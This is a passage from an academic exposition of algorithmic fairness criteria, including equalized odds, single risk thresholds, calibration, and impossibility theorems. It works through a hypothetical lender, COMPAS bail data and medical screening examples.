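Our lender could achieve equal opportunity by refusing only 160 randomly chosen people from the 500 in group A with a 60% risk of default, while leaving its rule for group B unchanged. About 64 of the 160 would have repaid, which is 10.8% of group A's good payers, the same share as in group B. The lender would make 340 more loans, and about 204 of those borrowers would default. It would still refuse everyone in group B with the same 60% risk.

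Full equalized odds is harder to reach. One way is to leave group A alone and make decisions about group B worse:

| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused at 30% risk | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 248 of 300 |
| Refused at 60% risk | 500 of 500 | 200 of 200 | 193 of 200 |
| Refused among those who would repay | 33.9% | 10.8% | 33.9% |
| Refused among those who would default | 73.2% | 46.2% | 73.2% |

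Both error rates now match across the groups. But the lender refuses about 171 more people in group B who would have repaid, and nobody in group A is better off. The lender could equalize the rates in other ways, and Hardt and colleagues would have it choose the one that costs it least. Still, under equalized odds the lender can do no better for any group than for the group its score predicts worst.

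Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage. The requirement shifts the burden of the model's mistakes from people in the group it predicts badly to the decision-maker, who loses business or makes bad loans and so has a reason to collect better information about everyone. In our example the shift is only partial, because the people in group B who would repay but are now refused also lose out. The lender still has an incentive to improve its predictions, because as they improve, error rates fall in both groups and satisfying equalized odds costs the lender less.

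Hellman also prefers improving predictions to setting separate thresholds for each group. American law would probably treat separate thresholds for different races as racial discrimination. A model might instead use race to select which other facts go into a prediction. For example, unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants, so a model that doesn't use race could give some Black defendants inaccurate scores. Hellman argues that the law is more open to this use of race than many designers assume. Another option is to make mistakes less harmful. Unequal false positive rates would matter less if a high score led to support services instead of jail.

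### Qualification instead of outcome

Another problem with equalized odds, even with better procedures, is that it puts two equally reliable borrowers in different categories if one defaults because of bad luck. A revised version, which treats the criterion as a demand of procedural fairness, makes two changes to avoid this.

One change is to sort people by whether they were qualified at the time of the decision. Some qualifications are facts about the past, such as whether a defendant committed the crime. Others are dispositions. For example, a borrower might be qualified if their actual chance of default is below 50%, even if they later default. This chance is a fact about the borrower and the world, so it may differ from risk as used so far, which depends on what the lender can see.

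The other change is to compare people's chances of being misclassified rather than the error rates that result. Equally qualified people must have the same chance, whatever their group. A fair procedure can still produce unequal error rates by luck, just as a fair coin can land heads seven times out of ten. The revised version does not count such differences as unfair.

Together, these changes answer the objection based on the labelled coins in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. A predictor who goes by the labels classifies every coin's disposition correctly, even when the toss comes out the other way. Error rates can differ between two groups of coins under the standard version, but there are no errors under the revised version.

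By the same reasoning, our lender would be fair if each applicant's score were their actual chance of default, because it would refuse no qualified applicants in either group. But suppose half of the applicants at the 60% level have an actual default risk of 30%, the other half have a risk of 90%, and the lender can't tell them apart. The scores are still calibrated, and the lender still treats people alike given what it knows. But it refuses 250 of group A's 750 qualified applicants (33%) and 100 of group B's 900 (11%). Under the revised version, this difference is unfair.

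Poverty and exclusion often create evidence that someone is unreliable even when they are not, which worries supporters of comparing people with the same outcome. For example, a person with few legitimate job opportunities may look likely to reoffend when they are not. A court that follows the evidence will therefore misjudge low-risk people from poor neighbourhoods more often than low-risk people from rich ones.

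Supporters can hold that the procedure was unfair even if the lender did its best with the information it had and is not to blame. They can add that we normally expect people to gather evidence before making important decisions. That would be hard to explain if fairness depended only on the evidence they already had, because a lender could then make its decisions fair by choosing not to find out more.

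The revised version is harder to check than the original. An evaluator can eventually observe who repaid, but can never observe a borrower's chance of repaying, and estimating that chance from records again requires deciding which people count as similar. ProPublica's figures alone cannot establish whether COMPAS violates the revised version, because they count defendants who were not arrested again, and some of those may have been dangerous people who happened not to reoffend or whom the police never caught.

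## The case for treating equally risky people alike

A lender can only act on an estimate of each applicant's risk. One group of researchers concludes that a fair decision-maker should usually make this estimate as accurate as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues developed this position for decisions about whom to jail before trial in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). Corbett-Davies and Goel extended it to other decisions in a 2018 paper. In the 2023 revision, written with three more authors, they kept the single threshold for some decisions and gave it up for others.

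### Deriving the threshold

A yes-or-no decision about an uncertain outcome can end in four ways. The 2018 paper assigns each a benefit (b) or a cost (c), labeled with two digits. The first digit stands for the decision, with 1 for detaining a defendant or refusing a loan, and the second stands for the outcome.

| Decision | Outcome positive | Outcome negative |
|---|---|---|
| Detain or refuse | benefit b11 | cost c10 |
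| Release or approve | cost c01 | benefit b00 |

For a person whose risk is r, the expected value of each decision is

detain or refuse: r × b11 − (1 − r) × c10

release or approve: (1 − r) × b00 − r × c01.

Detaining is at least as good as releasing when the first line is at least as large as the second. Collecting the terms in r gives the condition r ≥ t, where

t = (b00 + c10) / (b00 + b11 + c01 + c10).

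The numerator is what the decision-maker loses by detaining a harmless person instead of releasing them. The denominator is that loss plus what the decision-maker loses by releasing a dangerous person instead of detaining them. The threshold therefore rises as wrongful detention becomes more serious and falls as missed crimes become more serious.

Suppose our lender neither earns nor loses anything by refusing an applicant, so b11 and c10 are both zero. If it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $1,000 on a default, the threshold is 1,000 / 2,000, or 50%. If it loses $4,000 on a default instead, the threshold drops to 20%, and the lender should also refuse everyone at the 30% level.

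In the bail case, releasing a defendant is the baseline, so b00 and c01 are zero. Detaining someone always has a cost, c_det, which covers the social and financial effects of jail. If the person would have committed a crime, detention also brings a benefit, b_crime. So b11 is b_crime − c_det, c10 is c_det, and the formula reduces to

t = c_det / b_crime.

If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, a court should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50%. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 25%. The 2023 revision applies the same reasoning to diabetes tests, where the threshold is the cost of a test divided by the benefit of early treatment. A benefit 50 times the cost would justify testing anyone with a risk above 2%.

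Corbett-Davies and Goel want to separate the estimate of risk from the judgment of how bad detention is, which somebody still has to make. An algorithm may correctly estimate that a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a violent crime. The court must then choose a threshold for detention, and it may have better options than jail, such as rehabilitation.

### Why supporters call this equal treatment

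Group membership does not appear in the formula, so if the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, the best threshold is too. Using a different threshold for one group leads to a worse expected result. For example, the lender that refused 35% of each group lent to 150 people in group A with a 60% risk of default and turned away 150 people in group B with a 30% risk. By swapping them, it could make the same number of loans and expect 45 fewer defaults. A similar swap is possible whenever a decision-maker detains or refuses a less risky person while releasing or approving a riskier one.

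Economists call it taste-based discrimination when someone sacrifices profit or some other goal to avoid dealing with a group. The term comes from Gary Becker, whose original definition did not require prejudice and also covered employers who turn away good workers because they don't know how productive those workers are. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that applying a single, well-chosen threshold to accurate risk estimates rules out taste-based discrimination. They say it also rules out unjustified disparate impact, since any remaining gap between groups serves the decision's legitimate purpose.

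A second argument, which does not depend on adding up benefits, is that a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best way for a court to equalize detention rates or false positive rates is usually to set a different threshold for each race. The court might, for example, detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. A white defendant with a score of 5 would then be detained and a Black defendant with the same score released, because of their race. Supporters of a single threshold find this harder to justify than unequal error rates, which they think mostly reflect differences in the groups' risk distributions.

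A rule can satisfy one of the two arguments without satisfying the other. A court that detained everyone with a risk above 2% would hold all defendants to the same terrible standard.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending rates result from past social and economic discrimination. They think policymakers may try to reduce those differences, but that calling an algorithm unfair for detecting them is misleading. Their argument does not answer someone who accepts the risk estimates but wants lenders to bear part of the cost of past injustice.

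### Using group membership to estimate risk

Holding men and women to the same standard of risk may require a model that takes sex into account, which COMPAS does not. In Broward County, Corbett-Davies and Goel found in 2018 that women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with that score more than 60%. The 2023 revision gives these figures as about 55% and 65%. Both versions report that women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, and that this two-point difference held across the scale.

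A judge who detained everyone with a score of seven or more would therefore be stricter with women. Some women would go to jail while men at the same or higher risk went free. If the judge had risk estimates that took sex into account, he or she could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety.

According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, some judges already discount women's scores in their heads, and Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a sentencing case, the state's Supreme Court approved the use of separate tools because it makes the estimates more accurate. The defendant had objected on due process grounds, so the court did not decide whether this violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

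Race raises the same issue in medicine. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 adults from an American health survey. Earlier research suggests that a test is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. A model that used only age and body mass index (BMI) underestimated the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated that of white patients:

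| Patient | Estimate without race | Actual rate among similar patients | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, aged 30, BMI 21.5 | 1.15% | close to 2% | misses a useful test |
| White, aged 40, BMI 20.5 | 1.9% | 1.3% | has an unnecessary test |

With this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one they could expect to do more harm than good.

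The model uses race or sex only to estimate risk, and the decision-maker then applies the same threshold to everyone. But the practice has drawbacks, which get more weight in the 2023 revision than in the 2018 version. Race-specific medical tools might encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races. Sex-specific estimates might reduce defendants' trust in the courts by seeming to hold men and women to different standards. In some settings the law forbids such estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a score calculated without race or sex can also hold groups to different standards in practice, but they accept that leaving out these traits may sometimes be justified, especially when little accuracy is lost. When they predicted which patients at a hospital would have high medical costs, for example, leaving out race made little difference to accuracy.

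### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that a given mistake is equally harmful whoever it affects, that the score equals the true risk, and that the value of one decision doesn't depend on the others. It also assumes that the decision-maker has the resources to take the best action for every person and cares only about expected results, not about how uncertain they are. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simplify further by treating all violent crimes as equally harmful and ignoring long-term effects.

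Corbett-Davies and Goel call errors in the recorded outcomes perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. When the score does not track risk, they recommend improving the estimates. When the other assumptions fail, they allow departures from the single threshold.

Jailing a single parent may do more harm than jailing someone without children. Both versions of the paper say that a policymaker could reasonably set different risk thresholds for detaining them. If the benefit of preventing a crime is four times the usual harm of detention, the ordinary threshold is 25%. If detaining a single parent does 50% more harm than usual, the threshold for single parents is 37.5%. The 2018 version also raises the hypothetical that detaining Black defendants may do more harm to society than detaining white defendants, which could justify different thresholds by race.

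This is a large concession, because someone who favours equal overall rates can argue that refusing a loan to a member of group A compounds an earlier injustice, and can enter that harm in the formula as a cost. Suppose the harm is valued at $1,000 for each refused applicant in group A who would have repaid. If the lender makes $1,000 on a good loan and loses $1,000 on a bad one, group A's risk threshold rises from 50% to 67%. The lender should then approve everyone in group A, but would still refuse applicants in group B with a 60% risk. The formula can't settle whether to include that harm or whose costs to count. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the best threshold for a bank may not be the best one for society.

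Anyone who would benefit from a diabetes test can have one, but a lender may have more good applicants than money. Helping one person then means turning away another, and the 2018 paper allows policymakers to give some groups priority. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues illustrate the choice with a simulated city that pays for rides to court, because people who miss a hearing often end up in jail. The city has $10,000 to spend, and 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents have hearings. Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. The city gets the most extra appearances, 730, if about 30% of the rides go to Black residents, and 710 if half do.

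Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do not think either option is correct. Even for someone indifferent to race, risk alone would not be enough to decide, because rides for two people who are equally likely to miss court may differ greatly in price.

A university may value an applicant partly for what they add to the rest of the class, so the value of admitting one person depends on who else gets in. The 2018 version says that this can justify different standards for different groups. The revision develops this idea with a hypothetical admissions committee whose members all want a class that is both well prepared and diverse, but disagree about how much each goal matters. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that every efficient policy admits the strongest applicants within each group, but the cut-offs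 for different groups may be the same or different. American colleges can no longer choose freely among these policies, because the Supreme Court barred explicit consideration of race in admissions in 2023. They may still seek other kinds of diversity, such as economic or geographic.

Decisions can also have spillover effects. Separate lending standards, for example, might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. The 2018 version also cites a theoretical model of hiring in which separate thresholds encourage an under-represented group to invest in education, until employers no longer need separate thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel admit that such effects are hard to measure.

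Their 2023 advice therefore goes beyond using one threshold. They tell designers to work out what each policy would do and to face the trade-offs openly, much as legislators should. They also cite surveys that asked Americans how to balance competing aims when an algorithm allocates government benefits.

### Whether fairness constraints can hurt everyone

A 2019 Idaho bill would have required tools for assessing defendants before trial to have equal error rates across groups. The requirement did not become law, but the revision cites it as a sign that lawmakers take such criteria seriously. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that enforcing these criteria can harm the groups lawmakers want to protect.

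Diabetes tests are their clearest case, because each patient bears both the cost of the test and the cost of going without it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculated what equal rates would require:

| Rule | Threshold for white patients | Threshold for Asian patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.5% | 1.5% | 76% of white and 93% of Asian patients tested |
| Equal testing rates | about 1% | about 2.5% | about 85% of each group tested |
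| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.7% of those with diabetes missed in each group |

If everyone faces the same risk threshold, screening misses 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who do. Either way of removing this gap means testing white patients with a 1.2% risk, who can expect to be worse off for it, and not testing Asian patients with a 2% risk, who would probably benefit. Nobody gains enough to make up for this, so equal miss rates would be hard to defend here.

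Bail is a less clear case. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They assumed that it was best to detain defendants whose risk was above 25%. The best way to equalize false positive rates was then to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. The paper prints these two figures the other way round, which contradicts its explanation. Courts would jail white defendants with a 20% risk, although detaining them does more harm than good, and release Black defendants with a 28% risk. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, the extra crime would fall mainly on Black communities.

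Both groups lose only if we add up the gains and losses within each group. The Black defendants who go free are better off, while their victims are worse off. A patient who misses a test is different, because the test's benefits and burdens would have fallen on the same person. Anyone who agrees with Hellman that benefits to some members of a group do not make up for errors about others will find the bail argument much less convincing.

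A hospital programme for patients with complex needs gives a more concrete example. In the revision's analysis of data resembling a real hospital's, about 1,000 of nearly 50,000 patients could join. The hospital might simply enrol those most likely to have high medical costs, or it might require equal false negative rates for Black and white patients:

| Rule | Enrolled patients who had high costs | Black patients enrolled |
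|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have high costs | 758 | 205 |
| Equal false negative rates | 747 | 113 |

Equalizing error rates nearly halves the number of Black patients enrolled and also finds fewer high-cost patients. Black patients had high costs more often, so the unconstrained rule missed a smaller share of those with high costs, and equalizing the rates meant raising the enrollment threshold for Black patients. (Cost is a poor measure of how sick someone is, but that is a separate problem with both rules.) Among women aged 25 to 34, however, Black patients had lower costs, and the same constraint increased the number enrolled. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this, but ask why the hospital should choose the exact point at which error rates match instead of some other balance between the two aims.

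Their general theorems are also narrower than the claim that fairness constraints hurt everyone. The revision proves that equalized odds nearly always rules out every efficient policy, but it does not prove this for demographic parity or equal false positive rates, which are sometimes compatible with an efficient policy. The difference lies in the number of conditions. A university with limited places and two groups of applicants has two cut-offs to choose. The number of places sets one condition on them and demographic parity sets another, so a pair of cut-offs may satisfy both. Equalized odds sets two conditions instead of one, which makes three in total, and two cut-offs can almost never satisfy all three.

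Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, reach a similar result with a different method. They study support vector machines, a common type of classifier, and measure a group's welfare by how many of its members get the favourable decision. When designers tighten a parity requirement that already affects the classifier, its predictions always get worse, and in some cases both groups receive fewer favourable decisions.

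### Replies to the welfare argument

Philosophers call this kind of complaint the levelling-down objection, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces to Derek Parfit among others. It holds that less inequality is not desirable if the only way to get it is to make the better-off group worse off. The objection is strong against exact equality but weaker against a rule that sets a minimum for every group. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) discusses such a proposal by Mittelstadt and colleagues, who call it "leveling up". They suggest that if low selection rates or missed diagnoses harm people, designers should require an acceptable rate in each group, whether or not the rates match.

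Suppose our lender had to approve at least 80% of the applicants in each group who would repay. It already does so in group B. In group A it approves only 66% of them, so it would have to make about 205 more loans to applicants with a 60% risk of default, and about 82 of those loans would be repaid. Nobody in group B would lose a loan. The change would hurt the lender and the roughly 123 new borrowers who default, and applicants in group B with the same 60% risk could still object that they were refused loans while equally risky applicants in group A got them.

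This works only while the lender has money for more loans. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes harm caused by how designers enforce equality from harm that scarcity makes unavoidable. A hospital with 1,000 places cannot raise one group's share without lowering another's under any criterion, so a person losing a place is not an objection to the criterion the hospital uses.

Another reply concerns how to measure welfare. Hu and Chen criticize parity requirements, but they also complain that most methods in the field optimize benefits to the company that uses the model. They prove that for any set of decisions, including those made with a threshold based on equal costs, there are weights on people's welfare that would make those decisions the best available. If a loan matters more to a poor applicant than to a rich one, a lender that counts the two loans as equal gives less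 weight to the poor applicant's welfare. Someone who thinks society should give it equal or greater weight can accept the derivation and still want a different threshold.

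## Why the criteria cannot all be met

Each of the three comparisons has serious arguments behind it, but a lender can almost never pass all of them when base rates differ. Several groups of researchers proved this independently in 2016, while ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing over COMPAS. Their proofs need little more than arithmetic, and they apply to human decision-makers as well as to software. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers who studied educational and employment tests had already found similar conflicts by the 1970s.

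### Predictive values and error rates

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) starts from the measure that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, the positive predictive value (PPV). PPV is the share of flagged people who turn out positive. Our lender flags the people it refuses, and its PPV is 60% in both groups. Researchers call equal PPV across groups predictive parity.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It has pN positive members, and the lender flags all of them except the false negatives, so

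true positives = pN × (1 − FNR).

Among flagged people, there are (1 − PPV) false positives for every PPV true positives, so

false positives = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate divides this by the (1 − p)N people whose outcome is negative. N cancels, leaving

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula reproduces the lender's figures:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
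|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.695 | 0.667 | 0.732 | 33.9% |
| Group B | 0.351 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 10.8% |

Suppose the lender changes its decisions so that the groups have the same PPV and false negative rate. The last two factors are then equal, but p/(1 − p) is still twice as large in group A, so the false positive rate must be too. The lender can equalize any two of the three figures, but the third will then differ.

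In ProPublica's data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. This difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The observed ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants. Chouldechova concludes that the imbalance in false positive rates must persist at any cut-off where COMPAS has predictive parity.

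Chouldechova also calculates how the imbalance would affect penalties if courts gave everyone with a high score the same extra penalty. The average penalties of two groups would differ by the extra penalty times the difference in how often the groups get a high score. If a medium or high score added two years to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months more on average than white defendants who would not.

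The formula allows a narrow exception. A lender that refused only applicants who were certain to default would have no false positives and a PPV of 100% in both groups. If it refused 10% of defaulters in each group, all three figures would match despite the different base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola show that, when base rates differ, the only other exception is a decision with no true positives.

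### Calibration and average scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result about scores, before anyone chooses a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people whose outcome is positive have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: the same for people whose outcome is negative.

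The balance conditions apply the idea of equal error rates to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if harmless defendants in one group get higher scores than those in the other, they have "done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

The proof that Kleinberg and colleagues sketch takes two steps. If 500 people have a calibrated score of 60%, their scores add up to 300, and 300 of them turn out positive. The same holds at every score, so a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let y be the average score of the group's positive members and x the average score of its negative members. Then

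(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold in both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive person must have a score of 1 and every negative person a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates are equal, all three conditions can hold. For example, a lender could give every applicant the base rate as their score. The scores would be calibrated and balanced, but they would not help the lender tell applicants apart. Equal base rates do not guarantee balance, though, because a score may still separate positive cases from negative ones better in one group than in the other.

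Our lender's scores are calibrated, so they must be unbalanced. Defaulters' scores average 51.0% in group A and 40.0% in group B, and repayers' scores average 34.1% and 21.1%. The theorem assumes the lender already knows the true risk of everyone it can tell apart, so the conflict does not come from careless estimates.

### Overall rates and equal risk

Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria as well. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate, a group's overall refusal rate is

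FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

The gap between the groups' refusal rates is therefore the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). When our lender met equalized odds by refusing more people in group B, it refused 50% of group A and 44.1% of group B. This gap of 5.9 points is the 15-point gap in base rates times 0.393. It would disappear only if the lender refused repayers as often as defaulters.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove the general version of this conflict between criteria. When base rates differ, a score with the same distribution in both groups cannot be calibrated within each group, because calibration requires the groups' average scores to differ and identical distributions have the same average. If the score also has the same distribution in both groups among people who have the outcome, and among people who don't, it carries no information about the outcome.

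Suppose the lender treats equally risky people alike by ignoring group and refusing a fixed share of applicants at each of the three risk levels. The groups have equal shares of applicants at 30%, but half of group A is at 60% and half of group B is at 10%. Their overall refusal rates can match only if the lender refuses applicants at 10% risk as often as applicants at 60%. Equalized odds is stricter and holds only if the lender refuses the same share at all three levels, as a lottery that ignored risk would.

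### An exact total for the violations

These theorems show that some violation must occur, but not how large it must be. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) calculates the total violation for any score that is calibrated when the groups are pooled, even if it is miscalibrated within each group.

They measure two kinds of violation. Miscalibration at a given score is the difference between the groups in the share of people with that score who turn out positive. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Each difference gets a weight, which is the share of the population with that score or outcome, times g(1 − g), where g is group A's share of those people. The weight is therefore small where few people are, or where nearly all of them belong to one group. The identity is

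weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = MSE × [Pr(A | positive) − Pr(A | negative)].

MSE is the score's mean squared error, the average of (outcome − score)². Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

Our lender's mean squared error is 0.1785. Group A accounts for 61.2% of defaulters and 44.4% of repayers, a difference of 0.1683, so the budget is 0.1785 × 0.1683, or about 0.030. The scores are calibrated within groups, so all of it is imbalance:

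| | Gap in average scores | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.009 |
| Repayers | 0.130 | 0.164 | 0.021 |
| Total | | | 0.030 |

The proof uses the law of total covariance. The covariance of two variables equals their average covariance among people with the same value of a third variable, plus the covariance between the two variables' averages at each value of the third. Let Y be the outcome and Z the score, and let G equal 1 in group A and 0 in group B.

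Sorting people by score gives

Cov(Y, G) = E[Cov(Y, G | Z)] + Cov(E[Y | Z], E[G | Z]).

The first term on the right is the weighted miscalibration, C. Overall calibration means that E[Y | Z] = Z, which turns the last term into Cov(Z, G). So C = Cov(Y, G) − Cov(Z, G).

Sorting people by outcome gives

Cov(Z, G) = E[Cov(Z, G | Y)] + Cov(E[Z | Y], E[G | Y]).

Here the first term on the right is the weighted imbalance, B. Since Cov(Y, G) also equals Cov(Y, E[G | Y]), combining the two results gives

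B + C = Cov(Y − E[Z | Y], E[G | Y]).

Both expressions in this covariance depend only on Y, which has two values, so the covariance is Var(Y) times the product of their changes from Y = 0 to Y = 1. E[G | Y] changes by group A's share of the positive class minus its share of the negative class. The other expression changes by 1 minus the gap between the two classes' average scores, and overall calibration makes that gap Var(Z)/Var(Y). B + C is therefore (Var(Y) − Var(Z)) times the difference in group A's shares. For a score that is calibrated overall, Var(Y) − Var(Z) is the mean squared error, which for the lender is 0.2228 − 0.0443 = 0.1785.

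If B and C are both zero, either the score makes no errors or group A makes up the same share of each outcome class, which means the groups have equal base rates. B and C are both zero whenever each separate violation is zero, so Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows.

### What the identity implies for designers

The applicants determine Group A's share of defaulters and repayers, so for a given population the budget depends only on the score's accuracy. Changing a score without changing its mean squared error can only move the violations from one kind to another, while more accurate predictions reduce the total. Two changes to the lender's scores illustrate this. In the first, the lender gives everyone a score of 33.5%, the base rate for all applicants. In the second, it finds information that splits the applicants at the 60% level in each group into two halves, with risks of 30% and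 90%.

| Score | MSE | Miscalibration | Imbalance among defaulters | Imbalance among repayers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.5% for everyone | 0.223 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Original | 0.179 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| With better information | 0.147 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

The uniform score removes the imbalance but creates a larger amount of miscalibration. Better information lowers the total by about a sixth, but one part of it, the imbalance among defaulters, grows because group A has more of the defaulters whom the lender can now identify. Someone who cares mainly about that imbalance would not find the more accurate score fairer.

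The total is also a signed sum, so violations in opposite directions cancel. An imbalance of 0.05 against group A and a miscalibration of 0.02 in the other direction would give the same total as the lender's. Elzayn and Goldin stress that this cancellation is arithmetic and that they do not claim one wrong makes up for another.

They tested the identity on four datasets: COMPAS, incomes of American adults, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. On each, they trained four types of model with more and more of the available features, recalibrated the scores and sorted them into 20 bins. The measured totals closely followed the predicted ones, and fell as the models became more accurate. Since the identity is a theorem, the close match mainly shows that small samples and binning introduce little error.

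In their other experiment, which is more informative about practice, they tried nine settings from two popular fairness toolkits (five from FairLearn and four from AI Fairness 360) and a model of their own with an adjustable penalty on imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which raised the total. On some datasets, a penalty on imbalance among positive people also reduced imbalance among negative people. On COMPAS, it reversed the direction of the imbalance among negative people.

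The link between accuracy and the budget depends on the outcome having two values. Elzayn and Goldin describe an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model that uses only whether the outcome is above one half to predict 0.25 or 0.75. Group A makes up 10% of the people in the lower half and 90% of those in the upper half, but within each half, group is unrelated to the outcome. The predictions are calibrated and balanced at every level, even though they are imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ. A lender that predicted how much of a loan each borrower would repay might face a milder conflict than one that predicted default. But they also prove that the conflict returns under some fairly natural conditions, including that group A's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome.

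### Longer checklists

Matsui Smola and Smola argue that a designer cannot certify a model as fair by checking any finite list of criteria. Many criteria compare the average of some quantity in the two groups, such as the share of people refused. The paper represents the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each such criterion as a direction in that space. A model meets a criterion if the arrow is at right angles to that direction. Because the space has infinitely many dimensions, the arrow can be at right angles to every direction on a finite list and still have some length. The model would then fail a criterion whose direction lies along the arrow. The argument holds even when the base rates are equal.

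They also measured how much of the difference goes undetected when the criteria on a list test the directions in which the pooled data vary most. To leave only 10% of the squared difference undetected, the list needed 2 criteria on COMPAS, 12 on an income dataset comparing men and women, and 30 on Californian census data comparing white and non-white respondents. A single criterion designed for the particular pair of groups left between 0.6% and 4.2% undetected.

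The theorem is a good reason not to treat a passed audit as proof of fairness, but it does not show that every model is unfair, because a difference in data need not be unfair. If group A's applicants have moved house more often, some criterion will detect that whether or not it affects any loan. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application. A finite list of criteria can also be enough when the data are simple. Our lender's scores have only three values, so two comparisons (the share of each group at 10% and at 30%) would establish whether the groups' scores have the same distribution.

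### Proposed ways out

Exact equality is a strict standard that few auditors insist on. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of base rates, error rates and PPVs that two groups can have, using whole percentages. Requiring the groups to have exactly the same false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV left 3,640 combinations, while allowing differences of up to 10 percentage points left 199,314.

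They then looked for fair selections in five real datasets with 16 prediction tasks. For each task, they asked whether any set of people of a given size met all three criteria approximately, if 30% of those selected had to be false positives. Some of the results were:

| Task | Groups | Base rates | Share of people selected when a solution exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | Women, men | 20.9%, 24.2% | Any |
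| Maths exam, Ukraine | Rural, urban | 39.9%, 28.1% | 5–90% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Women, men | 90.1%, 44.8% | 5–10% |
| German exam, Ukraine | Rural, urban | 27.0%, 8.6% | None |

Bell and colleagues already knew the outcomes when they searched for a suitable set of people. They showed that such a set exists, but a lender that doesn't know who will default may have no way to find it.

A model that selects few people can also pass simply because its false positive rates are too low to differ by much. Suppose our lender refuses only 68 applicants from group A and 43 from group B, all chosen at random from those at the 60% risk level. In both groups, the PPV is 60% and the false negative rate is about 90%. The false positive rates are 4.6% and 2.3%, which is within a tolerance of 5 points, yet group A's good payers are still twice as likely to be refused.

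Tolerances help much less with calibrated scores. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that meeting their conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, and a formula from Matsui Smola and Smola quantifies this requirement. If base rates differ by 15 percentage points and neither imbalance may exceed 5 points, the average score of people with positive outcomes must be at least 67 points higher than that of people with negative outcomes in each group. For our lender, the difference is only 17 points in group A and 19 in group B.

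Another approach is to weaken one of the criteria. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, keep balance for both classes, which they call Equalized Odds, and replace calibration with Spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. In their simplest example, everyone who is positive scores two thirds and everyone who is negative scores one third. One group has one positive member out of three, and the other has two. The scores are balanced and both base rates lie within their range, but the scores are not calibrated.

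Spanning rules out some systematic errors, such as giving everyone in a group a score above its base rate, but it is very weak, because one score of 0 and one score of 1 in each group are enough to satisfy it. Nielsen and Stewart reply that they propose it only as a necessary condition, and that nobody can guarantee both Spanning and balance by assigning arbitrary 0s and 1s without knowing the outcomes. But a lender with many applicants could come close to meeting both by tossing a coin to give each applicant a 0 or a 1. The average score would be about one half in every outcome class of both groups, even though the scores would be useless for predicting who repays.

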